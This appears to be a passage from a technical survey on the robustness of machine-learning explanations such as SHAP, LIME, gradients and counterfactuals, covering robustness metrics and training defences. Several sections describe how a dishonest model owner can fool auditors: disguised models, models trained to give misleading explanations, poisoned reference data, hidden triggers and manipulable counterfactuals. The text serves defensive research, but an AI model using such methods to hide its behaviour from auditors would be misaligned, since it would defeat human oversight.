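With SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 caught every disguised model without a false alarm, but with LIME only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 did. Since LIME's range comes from the same experiments, an auditor would have little idea where to set the threshold for a new model. LIME is harder to defend because its queries are so unrealistic that even an undisguised model's answers to them look odd.

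Carmichael and Scheirer also repaired the explanations by discarding suspicious queries and drawing new ones. This brought the sensitive feature back to the top in every test except LIME on the crime data, where it reappeared more often in second place but not in first. The auditor needs realistic data of her own and must send many queries, which may be expensive or alert the bank. The tests didn't cover a bank that uses the disguise only occasionally.

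Kumar and Kasyap (2026), in *Crushing the Evidence*, report that this kind of detection misses manipulation built into the trained model itself. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also cites a proof that, for any explainer that meets certain natural conditions, there are models and datasets on which it cannot tell a fair model from an unfair one. Audits can still be useful, but they can't guarantee that a model is fair.

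### Models trained to give misleading explanations

Two models can give every real applicant the same result and still have different explanations. Suppose the loan form also lists monthly repayments, and everyone repays 2% of their debt each month. The bank's original model subtracts 0.02 for every £1,000 of debt. A second model ignores debt and subtracts 0.001 for every pound of monthly repayment. The applicant owes £10,000 and repays £200 a month, so both models subtract 0.20 and refuse her. But the gradient for debt is zero in the second model. As with perturbed inputs, a more faithful explainer would not help.

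Neural networks have far more room for such changes. Heo and colleagues (2019) trained existing image networks further, which changed their explanations across the whole dataset with little loss of accuracy. Anders and colleagues (2020) manipulated models for both images and credit data. Baniecki and Biecek list input gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation among the explainers that both attacks fooled.

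Checking a model's accuracy may not reveal that it has been manipulated. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) distinguishes manipulated models that are about as accurate as the original from those that make the same decisions, including the same mistakes. Two yes-or-no models that are both 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of cases. An auditor who has the original model can look for such disagreements, but won't find any if the manipulated model makes the same decisions.

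Noppel and Wressnegger also warn that developers might manipulate explanations by accident. For example, some penalise an image model during training when its explanations highlight the background instead of the object. The model may then learn to ignore the background, or it may only learn to produce explanations that look right.

Baniecki and Biecek pair Heo and colleagues' attack mainly with a defence by Wicker and colleagues, a certificate that limits how much an explanation can change while the model's weights stay within a given set. The certificate does not protect against a bank whose model has weights outside that set.

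A company that answers queries remotely can deceive users even more simply, by returning the explanation of a different, fair-looking model. Merrer and Trédan found that a user would need an impractically large number of queries to detect the deception.

### Poisoned reference data

The bank can mislead SHAP without changing the model by choosing different reference applicants. With the original reference applicants, income was the most important of the loan applicant's three features. If the bank supplies reference applicants who earn £31,000 on average, with debts and years in the job unchanged, her income scores −0.01 and becomes the least important feature.

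*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022), by Laberge and colleagues, showed that a company can pick such a sample while keeping it close to the honest data, which makes the bias hard to spot. The attack hides only one sensitive feature at a time and works only on the common form of SHAP that fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. In a related attack on a model of heart-attack risk, Baniecki and colleagues could make the average effect of sex on the prediction appear or disappear by altering three other features and leaving the patients' sex as recorded.

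Baniecki and Biecek list data poisoning among the attacks that no defence clearly addresses. If an auditor drew her own reference sample, the bank could not choose it, but she would need access to suitable data.

Even with an honest sample, the bank can choose how to present the features. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept the model fixed and grouped people's ages into ranges before running SHAP. An age of 30 may be unusual among a lender's customers, while "under 50" is typical and so seems to matter less. For one person in a census dataset used to predict income, grouping ages into 12 equal ranges moved age from first to fifth place. In some cases its rank changed by up to 20 places. Merging white and Asian people, or white and black people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost zero. Analysts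 often group data like this, so an auditor can't treat it as proof of bad intent. Hwang and colleagues call for tools and guidelines to check such choices, but don't test a defence.

### Hidden triggers

A trigger is an input pattern that changes how a manipulated model behaves. Viering and colleagues built an image network that labelled a photograph "otter" whether or not it contained a small sticker. The explanation looked normal without the sticker but changed drastically when it was added. An auditor who tests only ordinary photographs would not notice the manipulation.

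Noppel and colleagues extended the idea to attacks that also change the prediction. In one version, the trigger produces a wrong label and an explanation that draws attention away from the cause. In another, the label is wrong but the explanation matches the one for the unaltered image. Baniecki and Biecek found no defence that clearly addresses triggers aimed at explanations. Defences against triggers that change only predictions are far more common, and Noppel and Wressnegger suggest adapting them.

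### Unstable counterfactuals

Many counterfactual explainers start from the applicant's own data and move step by step towards an easier way to get a loan, stopping when no small step improves the result. Two applicants with similar data may therefore get different explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a company can exploit this to favour one group. In the paper's example, changing a man's age by half a year leads the explainer to a much easier way to get a loan.

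The experiments tested four search methods on deliberately manipulated models. The table gives the average size of the recommended changes, measured as a distance, for communities that the model had classed as at high risk of violent crime. The small change totalled less than two standard deviations across all 99 features.

| Search method | Mostly black communities | Other communities | Other communities, after the small change |
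|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| Wachter, fewer features changed | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| Guided by typical examples | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

An auditor who compared the first two columns would see roughly equal treatment, except perhaps with DiCE. After the small change, the favoured group's costs fell by a factor of 2.3 to 20. On German Credit they roughly halved. The manipulated models were at most about three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones.

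Slack and colleagues tested three defences on the crime data, using Wachter and colleagues' method. Adding random noise to the starting point cut the advantage from a factor of 20 to 1.2, but the model's accuracy was 75%, compared with 81% for an ordinary model. Using a model with a quarter of the parameters also made the advantage much smaller, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. Letting the search change fewer features weakened the attack with little loss of accuracy, though it leaves people fewer ways to get a better decision.

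Other researchers choose counterfactuals that remain valid after small changes. Earning £45,000 would bring the loan applicant's score to exactly 0.50, so falling even slightly short would mean another refusal. Pawelczyk and colleagues measure this risk with the recourse invalidation rate, which is essentially the chance that a small random change to the counterfactual undoes the favourable decision. If her eventual income varies around the target with a standard deviation of £1,000, the rate is 50% at £45,000, 16% at £46,000 and 2% at £47,000. Their explainer lowers the rate by recommending somewhat larger changes. Virgolin and Fracaros instead penalise recommendations that rely on the features most vulnerable to small random changes.

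Baniecki and Biecek list both methods as possible defences against Slack and colleagues' attack. But the methods protect the applicant after she has received a recommendation, whereas the attack changes where the search begins. Her recommendation can have a comfortable margin and still require far larger changes than her neighbour's.

Slack and colleagues also call for explainers that guarantee the best possible counterfactual, which would address the attack directly. If the explainer always found the counterfactual that required the least change from x, then altering x slightly could not lead to one that required less change from the same person, because the explainer would already have offered it.

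## Defining and measuring a robust explanation

An explanation is robust if a bounded change to the input causes only a bounded change in the explanation. Before testing a defence, researchers must decide which inputs to compare and how much the explanations may differ. These choices can determine whether an explainer passes.

### Restrictions and constraints

Noppel and Wressnegger build each definition from two parts. A restriction selects the pairs of inputs to compare, and a constraint limits how far the two explanations may differ. A system is robust around x if, for every x′,

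restriction(x, x′) ⇒ constraint(x, x′)

It is robust in general if this holds around every x. A definition may use either, both or neither of these restrictions:

- **Nearby inputs:** d(x, x′) ≤ δ.
- **Same class:** the model gives x and x′ the same label. If the label changes from dog to cat, the explanation answers a different question and should be free to change.

It also uses one of three constraints:

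- **Equality:** e(x) = e(x′).
- **Similarity:** d(e(x), e(x′)) ≤ ε.
- **Lipschitz bound:** d(e(x), e(x′)) ≤ K × d(x, x′), so the explanation may change at most K times as far as the input.

Noppel and Wressnegger also let one explanation be rescaled first, so that only the relative sizes of the scores count. The examples here omit that step. The table shows which of the twelve combinations they consider too strict and which they found in the literature.

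| Pairs compared | Equality | Similarity | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | too strict | too strict | in use |
| Same class | too strict | no example | no example |
| Nearby | in use | in use | in use |
| Nearby and same class | no example | in use | no example |

Requiring explanations to be equal for all inputs would give everybody the same explanation, and requiring equality within a class would allow only one explanation per class. Requiring equality only between nearby inputs still forces all inputs to share one explanation if the requirement holds everywhere and small steps lead from any input to any other, because the explanation stays the same at each step. Requiring equality is still useful around a single input, because a ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear region, and some certificates rely on that.

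Robustness around one input doesn't guarantee robustness everywhere. The loan model's gradient for years in the job jumps at five years. The applicant has 5.1 years, so her gradient stays the same for any change of less than 0.1 years. For someone with 5.01 years, the limit is 0.01 years. Another applicant could always be closer to five years, so no δ above zero works for everyone. Noppel and Wressnegger describe a similar conflict between two points in a two-class problem, where only δ = 0 works for both.

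An explanation can also meet one constraint and fail another. The loan model's gradient never changes by more than 0.03, so it meets the similarity constraint for all applicants with ε = 0.03, although that tolerance is larger than any of the applicant's own scores. Two people with 4.999 and 5.001 years in the job differ by 0.002 years, but their explanations differ by 0.03, 15 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the two get closer to five years, so the gradient meets no Lipschitz bound.

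A definition of robustness that protects against one attacker can help another. Comparing explanations only between inputs of the same class is enough against an attacker who changes the explanation while keeping the prediction fixed, but not against one who changes both. Every definition in the table helps an attacker who wants to change the prediction and keep the explanation, because they all reward explanations that stay the same. Requiring the explanation to change whenever the class does would stop this attacker, but would help one who wants to change both.

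### One name for several definitions

Noppel and Wressnegger found that *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) uses "attributional robustness" for a Lipschitz bound, while Ivankay and colleagues and Sarkar and colleagues use it for the similarity of explanations for nearby inputs of the same class. With K = 1 and ε = 0.03, the explanation for the person with 5.01 years in the job would fail the Lipschitz test but pass the similarity test.

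"Stability" has even more meanings. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), it is the average agreement between ten runs of one explainer on the same input. In *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026), it is how little an explanation's accuracy varies as the explanation becomes longer or shorter. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reserves "stability" for changes to the input and "robustness" for changes to the model, data or explainer's settings.

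### Scoring robustness

Most experiments report a score instead of a pass or fail. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, search the neighbourhood of x for the largest value of

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division and define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation within a distance r of x. For the loan applicant, with r = 0.2 years and the other features fixed, max-sensitivity is 0.03, while the largest ratio is about 0.3.

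Later papers have used the name "max-sensitivity" for other formulas, so readers can't compare the numbers across these papers. *FRInGe* (2026) rescales the explanations and divides by the change in the input, and *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) records the largest change in any single score.

Both papers also estimate the maximum from random changes, ten per input in *FRInGe* and 50 in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. This works for the loan applicant because a quarter of random changes of up to 0.2 years would take her below five years, so ten tries would miss the jump only about 6% of the time. Random changes are much less likely to find the worst case in an image with thousands of pixels, as Ghorbani and colleagues showed by comparing attacks with noise.

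Other scores use the average change. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) compute 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation under ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise or retraining. This score is useful for a hospital worried about noisy equipment, but an average can hide a rare, large change that an attacker would look for.

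Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measure robustness by averaging over attacks of increasing strength on classifiers that detect phishing and network intrusions. They divide the change in SHAP values at each strength by the change at the greatest strength, and subtract the average of these ratios from 1. In one test, an attack barely changed a phishing detector's accuracy, yet the explanations scored close to zero. But the score doesn't show how large the changes were. If the change grows in proportion to the attack's strength, the score is 0.5 whether the SHAP values barely move or change completely. Rajhans and Khawarev therefore advise against using it to compare the size of the changes between models.

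### Comparing two explanations

All these scores need a way to measure the difference between two explanations. The simplest is the distance between the two lists of scores. Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models*, survey the alternatives, which include four common measures of similarity:

- **Top-k overlap** is the share of the k highest-scoring features that are the same in both explanations.
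- **Spearman correlation** compares ranks. With n features and no ties, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks.
- **Kendall correlation** takes every pair of features, subtracts the number of pairs that the explanations put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, and divides by the total number of pairs.
- **Cosine similarity** is (a · b)/(‖a‖‖b‖) for explanations a and b. It is 1 if all scores keep their proportions.

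Suppose a lender uses five features, and an attacker can produce either of two altered explanations.

| Feature | Original | Reshuffled | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Debt | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Years in job | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Age | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Savings | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| **Cosine similarity to original** | | 0.999 | 0.58 |
| **Spearman correlation** | | 0 | 1 |
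| **Kendall correlation** | | −0.2 | 1 |
| **Top-2 overlap** | | 50% | 100% |

For the reshuffled explanation, the products of matching scores add up to 0.812, and the squares of each explanation's scores add up to 0.813. The cosine similarity is 0.812/0.813, or 0.999, so the explanation seems unchanged. The ranks differ by 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3, and the squares of these differences add up to 20. The Spearman correlation is therefore 1 − 120/120 = 0, so by that measure the two explanations are unrelated.

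Income still dominates after the reshuffle, so someone who only wants the main reason would lose nothing. Flattening the scores hides that income nearly decided the case alone, but the rank measures do not detect this change. Jyoti and colleagues found that papers on attacks often report Spearman correlation, while papers on defences mostly use Kendall correlation and top-k overlap. A defence can therefore score well on these measures and still let an attacker flatten the scores.

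### When the model itself is unstable

The main objection to all these scores is that they can penalise a correct explainer. If the model's gradient changes, a faithful explanation should change too. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that first checks whether a feature is above 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features. A correct explainer would then give them different explanations.

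Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments partly support the objection. On the same kind of artificial data, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier but erratic ones of a small neural network, so stability depended on the model. But it also depended on the explainer, since LIME was particularly unstable when explaining a single network that classified handwritten digits, more so than gradient-based methods.

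They argue that the right amount of robustness depends on the purpose. A developer looking for faults needs to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise. Someone using the model to learn about a disease or market needs the patterns that hold across similar cases, so the explanation may have to be more robust than the model.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, tried to account for the model's behaviour by dividing the percentage change in the explanation by the change in the model's output, or by the percentage change in the network's internal values. A large change in the explanation then counts for less if the output or internal values also changed a lot. They tested gradient methods, LIME and SHAP on 100 people from each of three datasets, about credit, bail and income, with 50 altered copies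 of each person's data. No explainer was completely stable, but SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on average.

Dividing by the change in output doesn't fully answer the objection. In the max(x₁, x₂) example, the gradient flips while the output stays the same, so a correct gradient would get a very bad score. The network's internal values may show that the model has switched features, but an outside auditor can rarely see them.

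### Similar inputs according to the model

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, change which inputs count as similar. Most tests compare images that look alike to people or are numerically close, but a badly trained model may treat such images very differently. Kiourti and colleagues call x′ similar to x if

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

where F is the logit of the class predicted for x, meaning the model's raw score before it is turned into a probability. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between e(x) and e(x′) over these similar inputs. Lower is better.

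Random noise is a poor way to find such inputs. In one of their tests, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the model misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. They instead train a generative adversarial network for each image. A generator makes new images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from about 1,500 copies of the original, which pushes the new images towards the original. Two other terms in the generator's loss reward images that keep the original's class and whose logit falls by up to δ, so that the results aren't all identical. Training takes about 46 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

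Kiourti and colleagues tested well-known explainers on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, training a good model and a poor one for each dataset. The good models were 84% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 95% on X-rays, and the poor ones were 57% and 77% accurate. The researchers expected a fair measure to rank the explainers in the same order on both models. On CIFAR-10, however, an existing sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for the good model but fourth for the poor one. On X-rays, it ranked guided backpropagation third for the good model and last for the poor one. OSR gave the same order for both models on every dataset.

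A consistent order is welcome, but it doesn't prove that OSR isolates the explainer's faults. The formula doesn't rescale the explanations, so an explainer whose scores are always small would look robust on any model. The examples shown also use a loose limit, δ = 5. If the other classes' logits stay fixed, a fall of 5 in the predicted class's logit divides its odds by about 150. A tighter limit wouldn't solve the basic problem, because the two inputs to max(x₁, x₂) have the same output but different, correct gradients.

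### Explanations that never change

A robustness score means little without a measure of faithfulness beside it. An explainer that named income as the only factor for every loan applicant would have a max-sensitivity of zero and perfect scores on both Sengupta and colleagues' formula and OSR. Yeh and colleagues point out that the explanation with the lowest possible sensitivity is always a "vacuous constant explanation".

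Yeh and colleagues' own measure is infidelity, which tests how well the explanation predicts what happens when the input changes by I:

average of [I · e(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

If the loan applicant's income falls by £10,000, her score falls by 0.10. The gradient of 0.01 per £1,000 predicts this exactly, so its error is zero. An explanation that assigns zero to every feature predicts no change, so its squared error is 0.01.

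Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, note that an explanation can't be perfect on faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and simplicity at once unless the model is linear. They let the user choose the balance. For two people with 4.9 and 5.1 years in the job, the true gradients are 0.03 and 0. A simple version of their method picks the scores a and b that minimise

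(a − 0.03)² + (b − 0)² + λ(a − b)²

When λ = 0, the scores are the true gradients. When λ = 1, the scores are 0.02 and 0.01, and both approach 0.015 as λ grows. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people audited a model better with faithful explanations, but worked out what would happen in other cases better with robust ones.

The evidence on whether more stable explanations are less faithful is mixed. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust explainer but the least faithful. In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, smoothing an explanation usually lowered both its sensitivity and its infidelity. The two groups measured faithfulness differently. Kiourti and colleagues replaced random sets of pixels with baseline values and checked whether the pixels' scores matched the fall in the logit. Yeh and colleagues averaged the squared error over a chosen range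 of changes to the input.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* places the real conflict between faithfulness at x and faithfulness averaged over its neighbourhood. The loan applicant's gradient for years in the job is 0 at 5.1 years, but averages 0.012 between 4.6 and 5.6 years. The exact gradient has no error for changes of 0.05 years in either direction, while the average has some, but for changes of half a year either way the average has half the infidelity of the exact gradient.

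## Training models to have stable explanations

Several research groups train the model so that its gradient changes less between similar inputs, and leave the explainer unchanged. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) points out that integrated gradients therefore keeps all its mathematical properties. Only the people who train the model can use this approach, so it helps an honest bank against tampered inputs but offers no protection against a dishonest bank.

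### Penalising unstable attributions

An early method, *Robust Attribution Regularization*, chooses the model weights that minimise the average, over the training set, of

ℓ(x, y) + λ × max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

where the maximum is over every x′ within ε of x. The first term, ℓ, is the ordinary training loss, which is large when the model gives x a label other than the correct one, y. IG stands for integrated gradients with two alterations: the baseline is x itself, and the method explains the loss instead of the prediction. Each feature's score is therefore its share of the change in the loss between x and x′. The bars add up the sizes of these scores and ignore their signs, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

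Ignoring the signs of the scores keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling out. Suppose the loss is max(x₁, x₂) and the input moves in a straight line from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00). The first feature scores −0.005 and the second +0.005. These scores add up to zero because the loss is 1.00 at both ends, but their sizes add up to 0.01. With the signs kept and λ = 1, the formula becomes adversarial training, the standard defence for predictions, which finds the nearby input with the largest loss and trains the model on it. Adversarial training can miss a change in which feature determines the loss if the loss itself stays the same.

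The penalty depends on the size of the gradients as well as on how much the explanation changes, so the method makes gradients both smaller and steadier. For example, a linear loss has the same gradient everywhere, but its penalty is still ε times the sum of its absolute weights.

Training alternates between an attack step, which searches for the x′ with the largest penalty, and a second step, which adjusts the model's weights to reduce that penalty. The attack step needs second derivatives, as other attacks on gradient explanations do. The weight adjustment also needs them because it differentiates the input gradients with respect to the weights.

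The table compares ordinary training, adversarial training and a version of the method that combines adversarial training with the attribution penalty. Overlap is the share of the highest-scoring pixels that remain among the highest-scoring after Ghorbani and colleagues' attack on integrated gradients. It covers the top 1,000 pixels for the flower photographs and the top 100 for the other datasets.

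| Data | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: adversarial | Accuracy: with penalty | Overlap: ordinary | Overlap: adversarial | Overlap: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.2% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 47% | 63% | 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.9% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 39% | 46% | 72% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.7% | 54% | 69% | 74% |
| Flower | 86.8% | 83.8% | 82.4% | 8% | 56% | 66% |

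Adversarial training alone accounted for 48 of the 58 points of improvement on the flower photographs, so most of the gain there came from a defence designed to protect predictions. On Fashion-MNIST, it accounted for only 7 of the 33 points.

The penalty was also hard to minimise. When training on MNIST stopped, the ordinary loss was about 1, but the attribution term of a version without adversarial training was still between 10 and 20. Deeper networks made training very unstable, and *Robust Attribution Regularization* links this instability to the second derivatives.

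Later methods kept the search for a bad x′ but changed what they compare. *FAR* (2020) gives a general formula for finding the nearby input whose explanation differs most from a chosen target and training the model to reduce that difference. One special case is *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019), which trains the model so that its gradient resembles the image. Because x and x′ are close together, gradients that are each close to their own image must also be close to each other. On CIFAR-10, cosine distance worked better than straight-line distance, probably because pixels and gradients have very different scales and cosine distance ignores scale.

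### Penalising curvature

Other methods skip the search and reduce the curvature that makes explanations unstable. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ H* × L

where L is the length of any path from x to x′ and H* is the largest size of H, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Unlike the earlier curvature bound, this one allows the prediction to change slightly along the way. It suggests adding the sum of the squared entries of H to the training loss.

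For a CIFAR-10 image, which contains 3,072 numbers, H has more than nine million entries, and computing them takes one backward pass through the network per input number. Dombrowski and colleagues instead estimate the sum of the squared entries. They draw a random vector v whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1, and compute ‖Hv‖², whose average over many draws approaches that sum. Each draw needs two backward passes, one for the gradient and one to differentiate the gradient's product with v. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), which trains models to preserve the ranking of features, found the exact penalty usually infeasible and used it only on three tabular datasets.

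Two measures that need less computation also reduce the bound. H can be large only if the network's weights are large or its activation function bends sharply. Weight decay, a common training option that penalises large weights, keeps the weights small, and replacing ReLU with a smooth softplus curve makes the bend gentler. Dombrowski and colleagues got the most stable explanations on CIFAR-10 by combining both with the curvature penalty. However, their main test used random noise, which rarely produces the worst case.

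Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, penalise only the largest eigenvalue of H, which measures the curvature in the worst direction. If H has eigenvalues 3 and 4, the squared entries add up to 25, while this penalty is 4. Since a ReLU network's own second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, they use the second derivatives of the loss:

H ≈ W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

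Here p is the list of class probabilities and W holds the gradients of the logits. The formula needs only first derivatives because all the curvature it captures comes from softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues report more robust explanations without a significant loss of accuracy. But the formula describes only the linear region around x, so it doesn't account for the jump in the gradient at the region's edge.

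Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, build the limit into the network. They first correct the measure of curvature. Multiplying a model's output by ten also multiplies H by ten, although the features keep their relative importance. They therefore divide by the size of the gradient:

C(x) = ‖H‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖

A small change of length r then alters the gradient by a proportion of at most about r × C. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had an average C of 271, so a change of length 0.001 could alter its gradient by up to about 27%.

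Their networks use a version of softplus that outputs zero when its input is zero. Ordinary softplus outputs (log 2)/β at that point. This offset grows without limit as the curve gets smoother, and it builds up from layer to layer. Training adjusts β separately for each layer and penalises large values of β. The networks also limit how much each layer can magnify its input. None of this requires second derivatives. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

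| Training method | Accuracy | Average C | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 271 | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 77.4% | 70 | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 77.3% | 70 | 160 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 77.2% | 89 | 270 |
| Low-curvature network and gradient penalty | 77.3% | 25 | 350 |
| Curvature penalty at training images (CURE) | 76.5% | 116 | 500 |
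| Adversarial training | 77.0% | 64 | 500 |

Softplus with weight decay reduced curvature as much as the new architecture and took no extra time. The architecture was most useful when combined with the gradient penalty, which cut C by more than 90% with almost no loss of accuracy. Under random noise, the gradients of the low-curvature models were about ten times as stable as an ordinary network's, in line with the theory. Srinivas and colleagues did not cover attention layers, which transformers depend on.

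### A larger learning rate

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, get a similar effect without a penalty by using a learning rate just below the point where training breaks down. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of each step.

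A loss with a single weight w shows why a higher learning rate reduces curvature. If the loss is ½aw², its curvature is a, and each training step multiplies w by 1 − ηa, where η is the learning rate. The weight settles at the minimum only if a is less than 2/η, because larger values make each step overshoot by more than the last. Mehrpanah and colleagues compare learning rates of 0.005 and 0.5 on their larger convolutional network, which in this example would give curvature limits of 400 and 4.

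That limit concerns curvature with respect to the weights, whereas explanations depend on curvature with respect to the input. The two are related because each layer multiplies its input by its weights. Existing theory gives

c × (largest input curvature) ≤ total weight curvature ≤ 2/η

on average, where c depends on the sizes of the weights and of the signals inside the network. A larger η therefore lowers the limit on input curvature, provided that c doesn't fall at the same time. Mehrpanah and colleagues assume that it doesn't, and confirmed this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The argument describes an average trend near the end of training. It may not hold for optimisers that adapt their own step sizes.

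They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. To measure sensitivity, they scaled each input gradient to length 1 and searched for the small change to the image that moved the gradient furthest, with a slight penalty for changing the model's output. Scores range from 0, if the gradient kept its direction, to 2, if it reversed. The table gives averages over 500 images.

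| Training method | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Smooth activation, before training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
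| Smooth activation, after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the model to tolerate small changes to its weights. The large learning rate nearly matched the gradient penalty on both measures, and training took about a quarter as long. The comparison doesn't include the attribution penalty of *Robust Attribution Regularization* or a direct penalty on H, so the time saved relative to those is unknown. In the last row, ResNet-50 had perfectly stable explanations, but its accuracy had fallen to the level of random guessing.

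The transformer's explanations were already fairly stable. The model also broke down at high learning rates until Mehrpanah and colleagues trained its final classification layer at one tenth the rate of the other layers.

Results on smaller images were less consistent. On CIFAR-10, the large learning rate reduced the sensitivity of ResNet-18's gradients from 0.35 to 0.24, but adversarial training reduced it to 0.18 and a smooth activation function to 0.08. The gradient penalty raised it to 0.57. For integrated gradients on the same network, the large learning rate raised sensitivity slightly, from 0.11 to 0.14. Mehrpanah and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on full ImageNet or on pretrained transformers, which many developers start from instead of training their own models.

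### Why attention maps don't benefit

A vision transformer divides an image into patches. In each layer, attention weights determine how much information each patch receives from the others, and many people read these weights as an explanation of which parts of the image the model used. Softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1.

Because of that constraint, stability depends instead on how unevenly a layer can spread its attention. If a layer splits its attention almost evenly between two patches, an attacker can perhaps move it from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), a distance of 0.28. If the layer can put all its attention on one patch, the attacker may be able to move it from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved in general that the lower the minimum entropy of a layer's attention, meaning the less evenly it can spread its weights, the further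 an attack could move them. A large learning rate steadies the gradient, but it also tends to increase the weight matrices that produce the attention scores. This lowers the minimum entropy and so leaves more room to manipulate the attention map.

The result gives only an upper limit on how far the map could move, so a concentrated map isn't necessarily unstable. In tests on Imagenette, however, most attention maps became less stable. The table gives their sensitivity (lower is better). It also covers a modified transformer whose attention weights don't have to add up to 1.

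| Explanation | Softmax: ordinary | Softmax: large rate | Modified: ordinary | Modified: large rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

The gradient penalty also made rollout and flow maps, which trace attention through successive layers, much less stable with softmax, so the problem isn't limited to the learning rate. Removing the constraint allowed the large learning rate to make three of the five explanations more stable. But the modified transformer was often less stable to begin with, and even after improving, its last-layer map was more than twice as sensitive as the ordinary softmax version. The benefit also depended on a particular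 activation function, and the change prevents developers from reusing pretrained weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues present this change as a test of their theory, not as a finished defence.

The large learning rate doesn't always make softmax attention less stable. In a small transformer trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced the sensitivity of the last layer's map from 0.91 to almost zero, although rollout became slightly less stable.

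### Stable explanations of the right evidence

A model can have a stable explanation and still rely on the wrong evidence, such as the background of a wildlife photograph. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, try to correct both problems at once. They add three terms to the ordinary loss:

- The **adversarial term** penalises differences between x and an attacked copy x′, both in the predicted probabilities and in the explanation.
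- The **guidance term** penalises differences between the explanation and a guide map of where the model should look.
- The **mixing term** blends two images of the same class and trains the model to give the blend the right label and a matching blend of the two explanations.

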